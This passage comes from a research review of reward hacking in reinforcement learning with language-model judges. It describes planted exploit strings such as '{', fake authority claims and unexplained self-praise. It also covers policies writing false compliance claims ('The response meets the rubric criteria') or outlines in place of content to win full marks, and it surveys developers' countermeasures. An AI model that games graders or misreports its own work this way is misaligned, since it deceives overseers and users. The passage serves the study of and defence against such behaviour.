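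Once most responses in a group are "{", the group's average acceptance rate approaches the 69% rate for "{" itself. Another "{" then does about as well as the group average, while "Thought process:", accepted 86% of the time, still beats it. Across all their experiments, Lyu and colleagues saw a second pattern take hold in six runs, each time with a higher FPR than the first. The policy can switch only if it is still writing the better exploit when the first one becomes common. In one run with the claimed-authority exploit, the promised proof had already disappeared from the policy's outputs, and the weaker exploit stayed.

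### Only hard problems led to exploitation

All the exploitation occurred on problems the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. Lyu and colleagues also did a matched set of runs on problems it had solved five to seven times, and none of those runs produced an exploit, even though some patterns had exposures as high as 9.4.

Most of this follows from the way GRPO rewards an accepted response more when the judge accepts fewer others in its group. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, and the standard deviation includes the usual correction for a small sample, each accepted response gets the advantage

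A = √(7(1 − q)/(8q))

An accepted response has an advantage A of about 2.47 if the judge accepts no others, and about 0.54 if it accepts six in total. In the first ten training steps, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. An accepted exploit's advantage was therefore about 2.6 times as large on a hard problem as on an easy one.

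Rejected exploits count too. A pattern spreads only if its FPR is above the average acceptance rate, and its expected advantage per response is roughly

(FPR − q) / √(q(1 − q))

For the judge that accepted "{" on 63% of problems, the expected advantage of "{" is about 1.0 where the judge accepts 21% of all responses. It is about zero where the judge accepts 64%, because writing "{" is then no better than trying to solve the problem. When Lyu and colleagues multiplied expected advantage by propensity, the product separated exploited from unexploited patterns even better than exposure did (99.3% of comparisons, against 97.4%), mainly because it correctly ranked the harmless patterns on easy problems lower.

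The two sets of problems also had different mixes of sources, and Lyu and colleagues did not train on sets drawn from a single source. But the difference in acceptance rates remained when they looked at one source, so difficulty is probably the main cause. This is awkward for developers because a policy has the most to learn from hard problems.

### Runs without planted patterns

In three control runs by Lyu and colleagues, policies without planted patterns did not exploit the judge within 300 steps. These runs used hard problems and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the most vulnerable judge in the study. Another unplanted policy, trained against the fine-tuned judge that Huang's policy had exploited, wrote 5 responses matching any of the patterns in 76,800 attempts. The natural exposure of all 14 patterns together was below 0.03 rewards per step, even for a judge that accepted every one. At exposure that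 low, the timing formula gives a wait of about 10,000 steps, but such a long extrapolation is hardly reliable.

But the policies trained by Zhao and colleagues and by Li, Wu and Liu collapsed into near-empty responses without any planted flaw. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the empty responses in Li, Wu and Liu's MATH runs became entrenched within about 170 steps. It concludes that an error becomes exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. The starting policies in the collapsed runs may well have written bare openers or empty responses more often than the one used by Lyu and colleagues. The flat control runs therefore don't show that natural exploitation is rare in general.

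Experiments with errors planted in rule-based verifiers, which use no language-model judge, suggest the same thing. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) had a verifier accept any answer to an arithmetic problem if the response contained a chosen trigger word. Gupta and Joshi report that final accuracy was 0.6% when the word was "python", compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. With "Certainly", accuracy leveled off at 64.3%. When the trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. Gupta and Joshi say the damage tracks the trigger's initial frequency multiplied by the advantage it brings, which is close to the expected-advantage score that Lyu and colleagues calculated.

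The two words had such different effects because the policy learned a different way of answering with each word. With "Certainly", it added a polite opener to its normal working, whereas with "python" it wrote something resembling a program and made up the output.

Whether a policy learns a wrong answer also depends on how many problems the judge accepts it for. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplication problems with a synthetic verifier that accepted exactly one wrong answer per problem. They varied only how many problems shared the same wrong answer, so the false-positive rate stayed constant. Wrong answers fell from about 13% of accepted responses to 2.5% when each worked on a single problem, but ended at 16% on average when the same one worked on all 64.

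The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so rewarding a wrong answer on one problem makes that answer more likely on others, and each rejection elsewhere makes it less likely. When Li, Pandey and Chen gave every problem its own parameters, the effect disappeared. The 16% average depends heavily on one collapsed run out of ten, and the median was 11%. But at a higher learning rate, all ten runs amplified the shared wrong answer. A developer therefore has reason to look first for wrong answers that the policy repeats across prompts, such as master keys.

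### What newer judges accept

Lyu and colleagues found fewer flaws in the most recent judges they tested, but the flaws that remained were not always smaller. Qwen3.6-35B, run without its thinking mode, accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems, "Thought process:" on 3.2% and a fake system notice on 0.6%. Its average acceptance rate over the 14 patterns was only about 6%. A developer who looked at that average would think the judge fairly safe, but a policy that occasionally writes "{" could exploit it quickly. Lyu and colleagues predicted no exploitation by step 300 for the starting policy with the smallest dose of "{", and they found none.

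The judge Qwen3.8-27B accepted only two strings, "Thought process:" and "True", and both rarely. Its exposure would have been below 0.17 even at the highest propensity measured for either string, so Lyu and colleagues did not train a policy against it. xVerify accepted no string on more than 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it.

These audits cover only 14 known patterns, and a larger policy might find others.

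### Timing the onset with planted biases

Rubric judges assess qualities such as tone and completeness, so it's harder to tell when a policy has stopped improving and started exploiting the judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a bias themselves. One judge scored each response against the rubric. A second checked for one chosen feature and added a bonus of 0.5 if it was present. The paper's main text describes the judges' scores but doesn't mention rationales.

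The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following tasks and medical questions, using Qwen3.5-27B for both judges. They logged the rubric score and the bonus separately, so they could identify when hacking began. They dated it to the step at which the bonus had made the reward diverge from the rubric score and the feature had become common in top-scoring responses.

| Task | Feature that earns the bonus | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
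|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical | self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | particular structure | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful responses. Within each task, a lower odds ratio was associated with a later onset. Wang and colleagues suggest that if a feature tends to accompany good work, ordinary learning makes it more common, and the policy then receives the bonus more often. In Lyu and colleagues' terms, learning the task raises the exploit's propensity.

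This is tentative, with only six data points. In two other settings, blessing phrases in instruction-following and a particular structure in medical answers, the policy never exploited the bonus. Wang and colleagues think the features were too rare there, which would be a direct effect of propensity and not of the odds ratio.

In five of the six runs, the feature became at least 40 percentage points more common in the 100 steps after the onset. The exception was the structural exploit, which spread more slowly. Qwen3-4B produced that structure only 66% of the time when asked directly for it, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Setting the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 did not change the link between the odds ratio and the onset, and the structural exploit still spread at about the same pace.

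### The judge's ability or its lead over the policy

A judge's flaws matter only in combination with a policy, so the speed of exploitation might depend on the gap in ability between the two. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Haosen Wang, 2026) compared this idea with a simpler one, that the speed depends on the judge's own ability.

Wang trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. The judges scored each solution without a reference answer and wrote no rationale. The reward was the difference between a judge's logits (raw scores) for "Yes" and "No", rescaled to between 0 and 1. The experiment covered 12 combinations of policy and judge, with two to four runs of each.

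For each combination, Wang set a threshold at which the judge accepted 80% of the policy's correct answers before training. The fooled fraction is then

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

where FPR₀ is the false-positive rate before training. It is 0 if the judge does no worse than at the start and 1 if it accepts every wrong answer. Wang measured pace by the first step at which h stayed at 0.5 or above, and depth by the average of h over steps 101 to 150. The judge's ability is its AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The table gives the results for judges from the Qwen family.

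| Judge | Policy | Judge's AUC | Half fooled (step) | Depth | Policy's accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 19 | 0.975 | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 21 | 0.965 | 61% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 26 | 0.816 | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 37 | 0.654 | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 192 (estimate) | 0.374 | 33% → 33% |
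| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 90 | 0.414 | 61% → 61% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 30 | 0.980 | 61% → 46.5% |

None of the 12 combinations improved the policy's accuracy on new problems by more than four percentage points at any evaluation, averaged over runs. To check whether the judges were the cause, Wang repeated the training, rewarding correct answers instead. The larger policy gained 5.4 points, so judge reward probably held it back. The smaller one gained 2.2, too little to distinguish from no change, so its failure to improve with the judges is weak evidence that they were the cause.

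The policies got wrong answers accepted without needing any planted patterns. Nearly all of the accepted wrong answers that Wang examined were fluent solutions with a mistake, rather than junk. For example, the 7-billion-parameter judge gave 0.82 to a solution that worked through a problem about three people's drawings correctly until the last line, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

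Exposure helps explain why this happened so early. The smaller policy got about three quarters of its training problems wrong at first, and the 3-billion-parameter judge accepted 26.5% of its wrong answers. With 64 responses per step, the judge accepted about 13 wrong answers per step. That is a far higher rate than in Lyu's two-pattern runs, where the first exploits earned reward on about 3 to 5 of 256 responses. The comparison is loose because "a fluent wrong answer" covers many different mistakes, but a policy clearly has much less to discover when the judge has no reference answer.

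Policies exploited better judges less deeply. Across the 12 combinations, the rank correlation between AUC and depth was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. In every model family, policies fooled the larger judge less deeply, although judges of similar size from different families varied a lot. This seems to contradict Lyu and colleagues, who found that accuracy on ordinary answers was no guide to exploitation. The results probably differ because the exploits did. AUC measures how well a judge spots ordinary wrong answers, which Wang's policies used to fool it, but is a poor guide to whether the judge will accept "{".

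Wang chose two comparisons of exploitation speed in advance. In one, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy faced a judge about six times its size, and the 1.5-billion-parameter policy faced one about five times its size. If a wider size gap protected the judge, the first judge should have lasted at least as long as the other, but it was half fooled by step 26 and the other by step 90. The second comparison also went against the gap explanation.

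Even so, 12 combinations are too few to settle the question. The onset of exploitation, measured at a fooled fraction of 0.3, had a correlation of 0.51 with AUC and 0.15 with the gap, and both intervals include zero. The two measures are also closely related, because the gap is calculated from AUC and the policy's accuracy, and there were only two policies. Even for depth, the data can't formally separate AUC from the gap.

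Wang also tried to forecast the results for three judges not used in the earlier runs. A predictor chosen from eight candidates ordered two of the three pairs correctly by depth, while plain AUC ordered all three correctly. A random ordering would get all three right one time in six.

Rubric grading provides some support for the judge explanation. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies of three sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, trained on medical questions against the same weak judge, which gave a yes-or-no decision on each criterion. At all three sizes, a panel of reference judges found that about 39% of the newly credited criteria did not deserve credit, and the figure rose by about 25 percentage points by the end of training. Larger policies did not exploit the judge noticeably more.

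Wang's design barely tests a judge that is clearly weaker than its policy. Qwen3-0.6B is smaller than the policy it graded, but it solves nearly as many problems (58.5% against 61%) and comes from a different model generation. The policy had half fooled Qwen3-0.6B by step 30 and the Qwen2.5 judge, which is the policy's own size, by step 21. It eventually fooled both almost completely.

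## Responses that vouch for their own quality

A policy can also try to win a verdict through self-advocacy, which is text in a response that asserts the response's own correctness, quality or compliance. Some responses include claims that the answer is correct, that somebody has checked the work, or that the response meets the grading criteria ("all instructions are followed", in an example from *AdvancedIF* (2025)). Others simply include praise, as when a policy refuses a task and then praises the refusal, which a later section describes.

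Some of these claims are easier to check than others. A judge can check a claim of compliance by reading the rest of the response. To check a claim of correctness, it has to work out the answer itself or compare the response with a reference answer. A claim that somebody checked the work is harder still, because it describes something outside the text, and the judge has nothing to examine unless the response shows the check.

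### How a claim can pass for evidence

Rubric criteria describe what a response should contain, and a claim can closely resemble that description. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained policies on RubricHub Science, a set of scientific questions with rubrics. For a question about how the pH of water depends on temperature, one criterion requires only that the response mention that water absorbs heat when it splits into ions, so a single sentence stating this is enough.

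Suppose another criterion asks for a derivation. The sentence "The result is derived step by step" matches the criterion's wording but provides no derivation. A judge that looks for matching wording will accept it. But a judge also can't ignore every statement of this kind, because some criteria require only a statement.

The judge in this study, Qwen3-32B, had little opportunity to detect the difference. It received the conversation and the whole rubric in one prompt, was instructed not to give explanations, and returned only true or false for each criterion. The reward was the usual weighted sum over criteria, divided by the total of the positive weights, so a response that meets every positive criterion and triggers no penalties scores 1.

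### Full marks for describing a derivation

Wang, Shi and colleagues at Meta and New York University compared two ways of preparing a small model for rubric training. In supervised fine-tuning, the small model learns to reproduce responses written by a larger teacher model. In on-policy distillation, the small model writes the responses itself and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. In both cases, only the teacher saw the rubric. They then trained the small model by reinforcement learning with the Qwen3-32B judge.

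After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the fine-tuned policy's responses for mentioning the rubric or describing their own correctness, structure or length. It flagged only 1.7% of the distilled policy's responses.

The task in one prompt was to derive a Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability of each arrangement of a physical system from its energy, with an added condition of minimum separation. The prompt also required the partition function, the sum that makes those probabilities add up to 1. The fine-tuned policy described a derivation without giving one. Its response listed a combinatorial count, then the partition function Z, then the final distribution. The response also contained claims that it was factual, clearly labeled and "at least 7000 words long", along with the sentence "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave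 it a score of 1.000.

The claim about length was almost certainly false. The judge's default limit on total input was 8,192 tokens, and 7,000 words of English usually take more than that.

The distilled policy gave actual formulas for the same prompt:

Z = Σ exp(−β Σᵢ nᵢεᵢ)

P = exp(−βE) / Z

It also stated that the sum is restricted to successive positions more than D apart. The judge gave this response 0.648. If both responses had appeared in the same GRPO group, training would have favored the one without a derivation.

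### Regrading with the same judge

Wang and colleagues estimated how much of the reward came from such claims by having Qwen3-32B regrade the flagged responses. This time, they told it to quote supporting text and not to give credit for claims of correctness or compliance alone. They regraded a separate run, described below, in a similar way.

| Training before reinforcement learning | Step | Flagged responses | Original mean score | Score after regrading |
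|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, teacher told to maximize the score | 600 | 75.2% (claims) | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| On-policy distillation | 600 | 1.7% (claims) | 0.894 | 0.889 |
| Fine-tuning, teacher told only to write a complete answer | 896 | 42.6% (outlines) | 0.677 | 0.362 |

In the first run, regrading reduced the score to 0.422, and checking the quotations lowered it by only another 0.018. But the judge received the warning about claims and the request for quotations together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

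Only 3,082 of the 4,096 responses in that sample were regraded. They lost an average of about 0.57 points each, on a scale where 1 is full credit. The others kept their original scores, so 0.404 may still be too high if the keyword search missed some claims.

It may also be too low, because a stricter prompt can lower the scores of honest responses. The distilled policy's small loss is weak evidence against this, since only 1.7% of its responses were regraded, and those lost roughly 0.3 points each.

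The gap between the two methods was much smaller under a different judge. For the final comparison on held-out questions, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini with a detailed warning about unsupported claims. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning scored 0.815, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning scored 0.829. With a 3-billion-parameter policy, the scores were 0.682 and 0.735. These results don't contradict the regrading, because the responses were different and GPT-4o-mini could withdraw credit only when it was highly confident that claims had replaced content. But they make the exact size of the inflation uncertain, especially since all the scores come from language models.

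The claims also weakened the training signal. At step 600, all eight responses received full rubric credit in 41.2% of the fine-tuned policy's groups. In those groups, the rubric score could no longer favor a real answer, although other parts of the reward, such as length penalties, could still differ between responses.

### Where the habit may have begun

The teacher that wrote the fine-tuning examples had instructions to maximize its rubric score without mentioning the rubric or the scoring. Wang and colleagues suggest that its responses may still have contained claims of compliance alongside real content. If so, the small model would have learned both, and reinforcement learning would then have strengthened the claims because the judge rewarded them.

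It fits Lyu and colleagues' finding about exposure, since the teacher may have accidentally planted the kind of exploit they planted on purpose. Without examples of such an exploit, self-praise can develop slowly, as it did in the planted-bias runs by Wang, Hao and colleagues.

On-policy distillation probably passes on fewer of these claims because the small model gets the teacher's probabilities only for text it has written itself. If it rarely starts a paragraph praising its own response, it gets little training on how to continue one.

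The instruction to maximize the score can't be the whole explanation, because in the separate run the teacher had no such instruction and the policy still learned to get credit for missing content by writing outlines. One response, on why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, contained directions to "Discuss the performance implications of defragmentation on SSDs" and to provide a quantitative example. It included neither the discussion nor the example, but the judge gave it 30 points out of 30.

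By step 896, 42.6% of responses had at least five bullet points that began with instructions such as "Discuss" or "Provide". Some of these may have been legitimate advice, which the detection rule can't distinguish from an outline of an unwritten answer. But the mean score fell from 0.677 to 0.362 when the judge had to find evidence that the content was present. Such outlines aren't strictly self-advocacy, because they don't claim to be good, but they exploit the judge's same mistake of treating a mention of the content as the content itself.

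### A policy that claimed compliance and broke the rules

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) reports how often policies trained with several rubric-based rewards summarized or assessed their own responses. On IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check, the untrained policy ended 10 responses with a summary or self-assessment, one of which explicitly claimed compliance with the instructions. After GRPO training with a reward called Rubric-ARM, it ended 133 responses that way, and 56 of them claimed compliance. On a second instruction-following test, the trained policy claimed compliance in 228 of 1,200 responses.

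Yet this policy failed 63% of IFEval's capitalization instructions. Its accuracy rose by 12.0 points under a looser check, which also tests the response without its first line, its last line or its markdown emphasis. So the policy often followed the instructions in the answer itself but broke them in the text around it. A closing sentence that claimed compliance may sometimes have broken the instruction itself.

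Not every rubric reward had this effect. Policies trained with the paper's own method, ReVeR, ended 15 to 23 responses with a summary or self-assessment and claimed compliance at most twice. A policy trained with another reward, Rubric-RM, made only one such claim but still failed 34% of the capitalization instructions, so a policy that rarely vouches for its responses may still fail to follow instructions. These comparisons between whole reward systems don't isolate the effect of having the judge write a rationale.

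### Persuasion tests without training

Fixed tests suggest that hand-written claims usually have a much smaller effect. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors to questions from six math benchmarks. They then added persuasive sentences and compared the scores from 14 judges, each of which gave a number from 0 to 5 and no explanation.

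They tested seven techniques, with five sentences for each. Two of the techniques are especially relevant to self-advocacy. The "authority" sentences say that a math expert has reviewed or verified the solution, and the "consistency" sentences say that the judge has approved similar work before. The table gives the lowest and highest changes in average score across the six benchmarks, for eight of the judges.

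| Judge | Expert verified the solution | Judge approved similar work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3% to +1.8% | −0.4% to +3.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | −4.1% to −0.6% | −0.8% to +2.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −1.2% to +2.6% | −1.2% to +3.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +3.3% to +6.2% | +2.8% to +8.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −4.3% to +0.7% | −2.7% to +1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −1.3% to +2.7% | +3.0% to +5.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +2.3% to +4.4% | +5.3% to +10.0% |
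| Llama 3.2 1B | +2.6% to +52.9% | +3.4% to +8.0% |

These percentages are relative to the original score. For Qwen2.5 72B, a 2.7% increase meant a rise from 3.46 to 3.55 out of 5. The 52.9% increase came from a very small judge on a benchmark with only 40 problems.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that all the judges are vulnerable, but claims of expert verification often lowered the score. GPT-4o mini gave solutions with these claims lower scores on every benchmark, and GPT-4o did so on five of six. For the four judges in the paper's main results, the claims raised scores by an average of 2.49% counting only the cases in which the score rose, and by about 1.5% when the cases in which it fell are included.

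Using both kinds of sentence from the table raised scores more than using either alone. With Qwen2.5 14B as the judge, the combination raised scores by 5.5% to 9.7%, while neither kind alone raised them by more than 3.4%.

Persuasion also affected pairwise comparisons, again with Qwen2.5 14B as the judge. In 100 comparisons between two sets of solutions, the first set initially won 36% of the time. When claims of expert verification were added to its solutions, it won 41%. The other set's share fell only from 41% to 40%, so most of the gain came from comparisons that had been ties.

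Telling the judge to ignore persuasion helped against some techniques but not others. Asking it to reason first tended to make the bias worse, because the persuasive language carried over into its justification.

### Why training could find much larger effects

Part of the difference comes from what the two studies measured. Hwang and colleagues added a sentence to wrong solutions, so they measured how much a claim adds to an existing answer. Wang, Shi and colleagues measured how much credit disappeared when a judge stopped accepting claims in place of content. The wrong solutions in Hwang and colleagues' study also started with fairly high scores, which left less room for a claim to raise them. GPT-4o gave these solutions averages of 2.58 to 3.29 out of 5, partly because the prompt asked it to consider clarity and completeness as well as correctness.

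But training also has advantages over writing claims by hand. Hwang and colleagues tried 35 sentences, while the judge graded about 2.5 million responses if every step of the 600-step run produced as many as the regraded sample. Training could try many wordings and combine the ones that worked, and even two fixed techniques were considerably stronger together than either was alone.

The policy can also fit its claims to the task. The Boltzmann response named the parts that a grader would expect, in a sensible order, whereas "A math expert reviewed this solution for accuracy" is the same for every problem. The policy never saw the rubric, but it could learn from the rewards which kinds of description the judge accepted.

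GRPO can turn a small advantage into a strong training signal because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose seven of eight responses earn 0.50, and the eighth earns 0.52 because of a persuasive sentence. The eighth gets an advantage of about 2.6, the same as if the judge had accepted it and rejected all the others. In real groups, rewards vary for many other reasons, which dilutes this effect, and Wang, Shi and colleagues used a variant with a different normalization. But training can still reinforce a claim that raises scores by only a few percent. If the judge reliably accepts the claim, the policy can gradually leave out the content the claim was supposed to describe.

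These explanations are plausible but untested. The two studies also used different judges, subjects and grading formats. A proper comparison would add the claims a trained policy produces to wrong answers, and have the same judge grade each answer with and without them.

### False claims to have checked the work

There is very little direct evidence on statements such as "I verified this result by substituting it back." The closest fixed test is Hwang and colleagues' set of authority sentences, but those credit an outside expert, not the writer of the solution. Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested a claim of authority and a promise of proof, but these don't report a check either, and both appeared without a worked solution.

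The training studies also don't compare the same wrong answer with and without a false statement that its writer checked it. The keyword search by Wang, Shi and colleagues grouped claims of correctness with remarks about structure, length and the rubric, so the 75.2% figure doesn't measure claimed checks separately.

A real check makes an answer more trustworthy. Wang and colleagues found that the longer responses from their distilled policies included checks of units and final expressions. A judge should give credit for a check only if it can follow the steps in the response, not if the response includes only a claim that a check took place. If judges rarely penalized such claims, a policy would benefit from adding one to every response, whether or not it had checked anything.

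### Developers' rules against self-praise

Developers had noticed self-advocacy well before the October 2026 experiments. In early training runs for *AdvancedIF*, Meta researchers saw their policy write lines such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" They trained Llama 4 Maverick with a reward of 1 if the response met every criterion and 0 otherwise. This kind of reward encourages blanket claims, since one sentence can address every criterion at once.

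The researchers first fine-tuned the judge on human gradings, teaching it to write a justification for each criterion before answering yes or no. Its agreement with human graders, measured by an F1 score where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.515 to 0.728. They found the fine-tuned judge harder to exploit than the original.

They also added two criteria to every rubric. One requires the response to be clean, without "weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation", and the other requires the last sentence to be complete. According to the researchers, this fully solved the problem in their experiments, and the artifacts returned when they removed the criteria. If the fine-tuned judge was still in use at that point, its written justifications weren't enough to prevent the artifacts. The researchers give examples but don't report how often the artifacts appeared. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based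 Reinforcement Learning*, from May 2026, lists the finding among early signs of a problem that researchers had not yet studied systematically.

The added criterion relies on the same judge that the policy had been fooling, but it is easier to apply, because self-praise is visible in the text, while checking whether a derivation is valid may take expert knowledge.

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, describe a harsher rule that gives a response a score of zero if it opens by praising the user's question or comments favorably on itself, however good the rest of it is. They developed the rule by examining responses with suspiciously high rewards from early training runs and sorting the tricks they found into categories.

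The filter is a prompt for a language model, which returns true or false for each feature and copies out the offending text, with no other explanation. The judge for the team's creative and empathetic tasks writes a reason along with each score. The researchers report that the defense prevented sudden jumps in reward and let them train for longer. They don't separate the effects of the rules against self-praise and flattery.

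The rule lists fairly specific patterns, such as "this response is" followed by praise, or a closing note that praises the response's completeness. A policy could learn to phrase its claims differently. For example, "The partition function Z is derived" would probably pass because it contains no praise and doesn't mention the response. Yet descriptions like this helped the Boltzmann response earn full marks.

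Another option is to tell the judge to ignore self-advocacy without punishing it. One of the grading prompts in *MetaRubric* (2026) instructs the judges not to reward "generic reassurance or unsupported certainty". In their GPT-4o-mini prompt, Wang, Shi and colleagues likewise specify that a self-certifying sentence must not cancel real evidence elsewhere in the response. This is fairer to a good answer with a boastful last line than giving zero to any response that praises itself, but unlike that rule, it works only if the judge can tell whether the evidence is there.

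A broad ban on self-assessment can also discourage honesty. It would cover statements like "I could not confirm this figure," and a policy that loses reward for these will learn to sound more certain than it should. The Ant Group rule largely avoids this by targeting only favorable comments.

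## Responses shaped to the judge's criteria and favorite justifications

A policy can earn undeserved credit without claiming that its answer is good, by filling the answer with things the judge tends to cite when it approves, such as advice to see a doctor, a favored technical term or a longer list of symptoms. Only some of these additions help the user.

The policy usually has no access to the rubric or the judge's rationale, but it can still learn the judge's preferences from the rewards, because rubrics for different prompts often have similar criteria. If many medical rubrics give points for recommending a doctor, a policy can learn to end every medical answer with that recommendation, even when the user has just seen a doctor.

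In their planted-bias runs, Wang, Hao and colleagues gave policies a bonus for phrases unrelated to the task. A judge that returned only 0 or 1 awarded the bonus for wording built around "empower" in one run and for closings such as "feel free to ask" in another. Both policies learned the phrases, while their rubric scores leveled off or fell. The "empower" policy's score on IFBench, a test of instruction following, fell from 31.7 before training to 27.3 after it. A policy trained without the bonus scored 33.3.

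### Judge errors and incomplete criteria

*MetaRubric*, by Fan and Yoon, gives an example of a judge error. A patient with a new stent asks how often to have follow-up visits and whether the answer depends on the region. One criterion requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only notes that guidelines differ between regions, and gives no schedule, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

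If the judge wrongly credits a response with meeting one criterion, the error can reverse what the policy learns. Suppose the criterion is worth 0.2, the response scores 0.6, and the group averages 0.5. Training then makes the response more likely. With correct grading it would have scored 0.4, and training would have made it less likely.

The criteria can also be incomplete. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a response that names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The rubric checks only the name of the capital, so even a judge that applies it perfectly gives the response full marks. Using a better judge would fix the stent error but not this one.

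Loosely worded criteria fall in between. If the stent criterion had read "considers the patient's location", a judge could have accepted the remark about regional guidelines without clearly making a mistake. *CARE* (2026) recommends rewriting a criterion that has a loophole and adding one where the rubric has a gap. A later section covers these repairs.

### How often the training judge was wrong

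*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, measures both problems. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on either about 12,500 medical prompts or about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as the gold standard.

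All five models received the same grading prompt, which asked for a written explanation and then a verdict on each criterion. On the untrained policy's responses, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both subjects.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge now accepted but had rejected at the previous checkpoint. They then calculated

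exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

With GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. These figures are conservative because a credit counted as wrong only if no panel member approved it.

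The rate could rise even if the policy wasn't getting better at fooling the judge, because mistakes will make up more of the new credit if real improvements run out while the judge keeps making mistakes. But the medical policies' scores on HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by physicians, also suggest exploitation. With the weak judge, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277, while with the strong judge it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

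Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare the training judges' explanations with the panel's in 53,447 cases where the judges had wrongly given credit. In 36% of cases, the judge gave credit though the response met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response only implied or didn't support as required. In the other 29%, the judge accepted a related idea or a general match of topic in place of the exact point.

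The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policies probably wrote more text that a lenient reader could count as meeting a criterion, and they don't seem to have found one particular trick.

### A well-applied rubric can still favor worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the starting model on 500 prompts. The three-model panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it didn't. On 304 of the 432 prompts left after excluding ties, the panel preferred the trained policy when it used the rubric and the starting model when it didn't.

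The judges without the rubric also rated each response from 1 to 7 and justified their scores:

| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Each judge on its own preferred the starting model on 68% to 73% of prompts, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual judge. But the judging prompt included a rule that a response listing many items and getting several wrong should score below a shorter, fully accurate one, which may have pushed all three toward the starting model. Many users would share that preference, but it is still built into the test. The researchers checked the panel's verdicts on individual criteria against those of medical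 and science experts, but not its overall preferences. They also ran each training configuration only once.

Overall quality fell in all four runs. The stronger judge cut the decline by more than half in both subjects. The decline was smallest in the science run with GPT-OSS-120B, where the trained policy still won only 37.6% of comparisons made without the rubric.

### Why these rubrics rewarded longer answers

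Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 12,956 medical criteria by what the judge had to check. For most of them, the judge only had to check whether something was present. The table also gives the share of criteria, weighted by points, that the starting model and the trained policy each met.

| What the criterion checks | Share of rubric weight | Met by starting model | Met by trained policy |
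|---|---|---|---|
| A specific factual statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Absence of something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Freedom from errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

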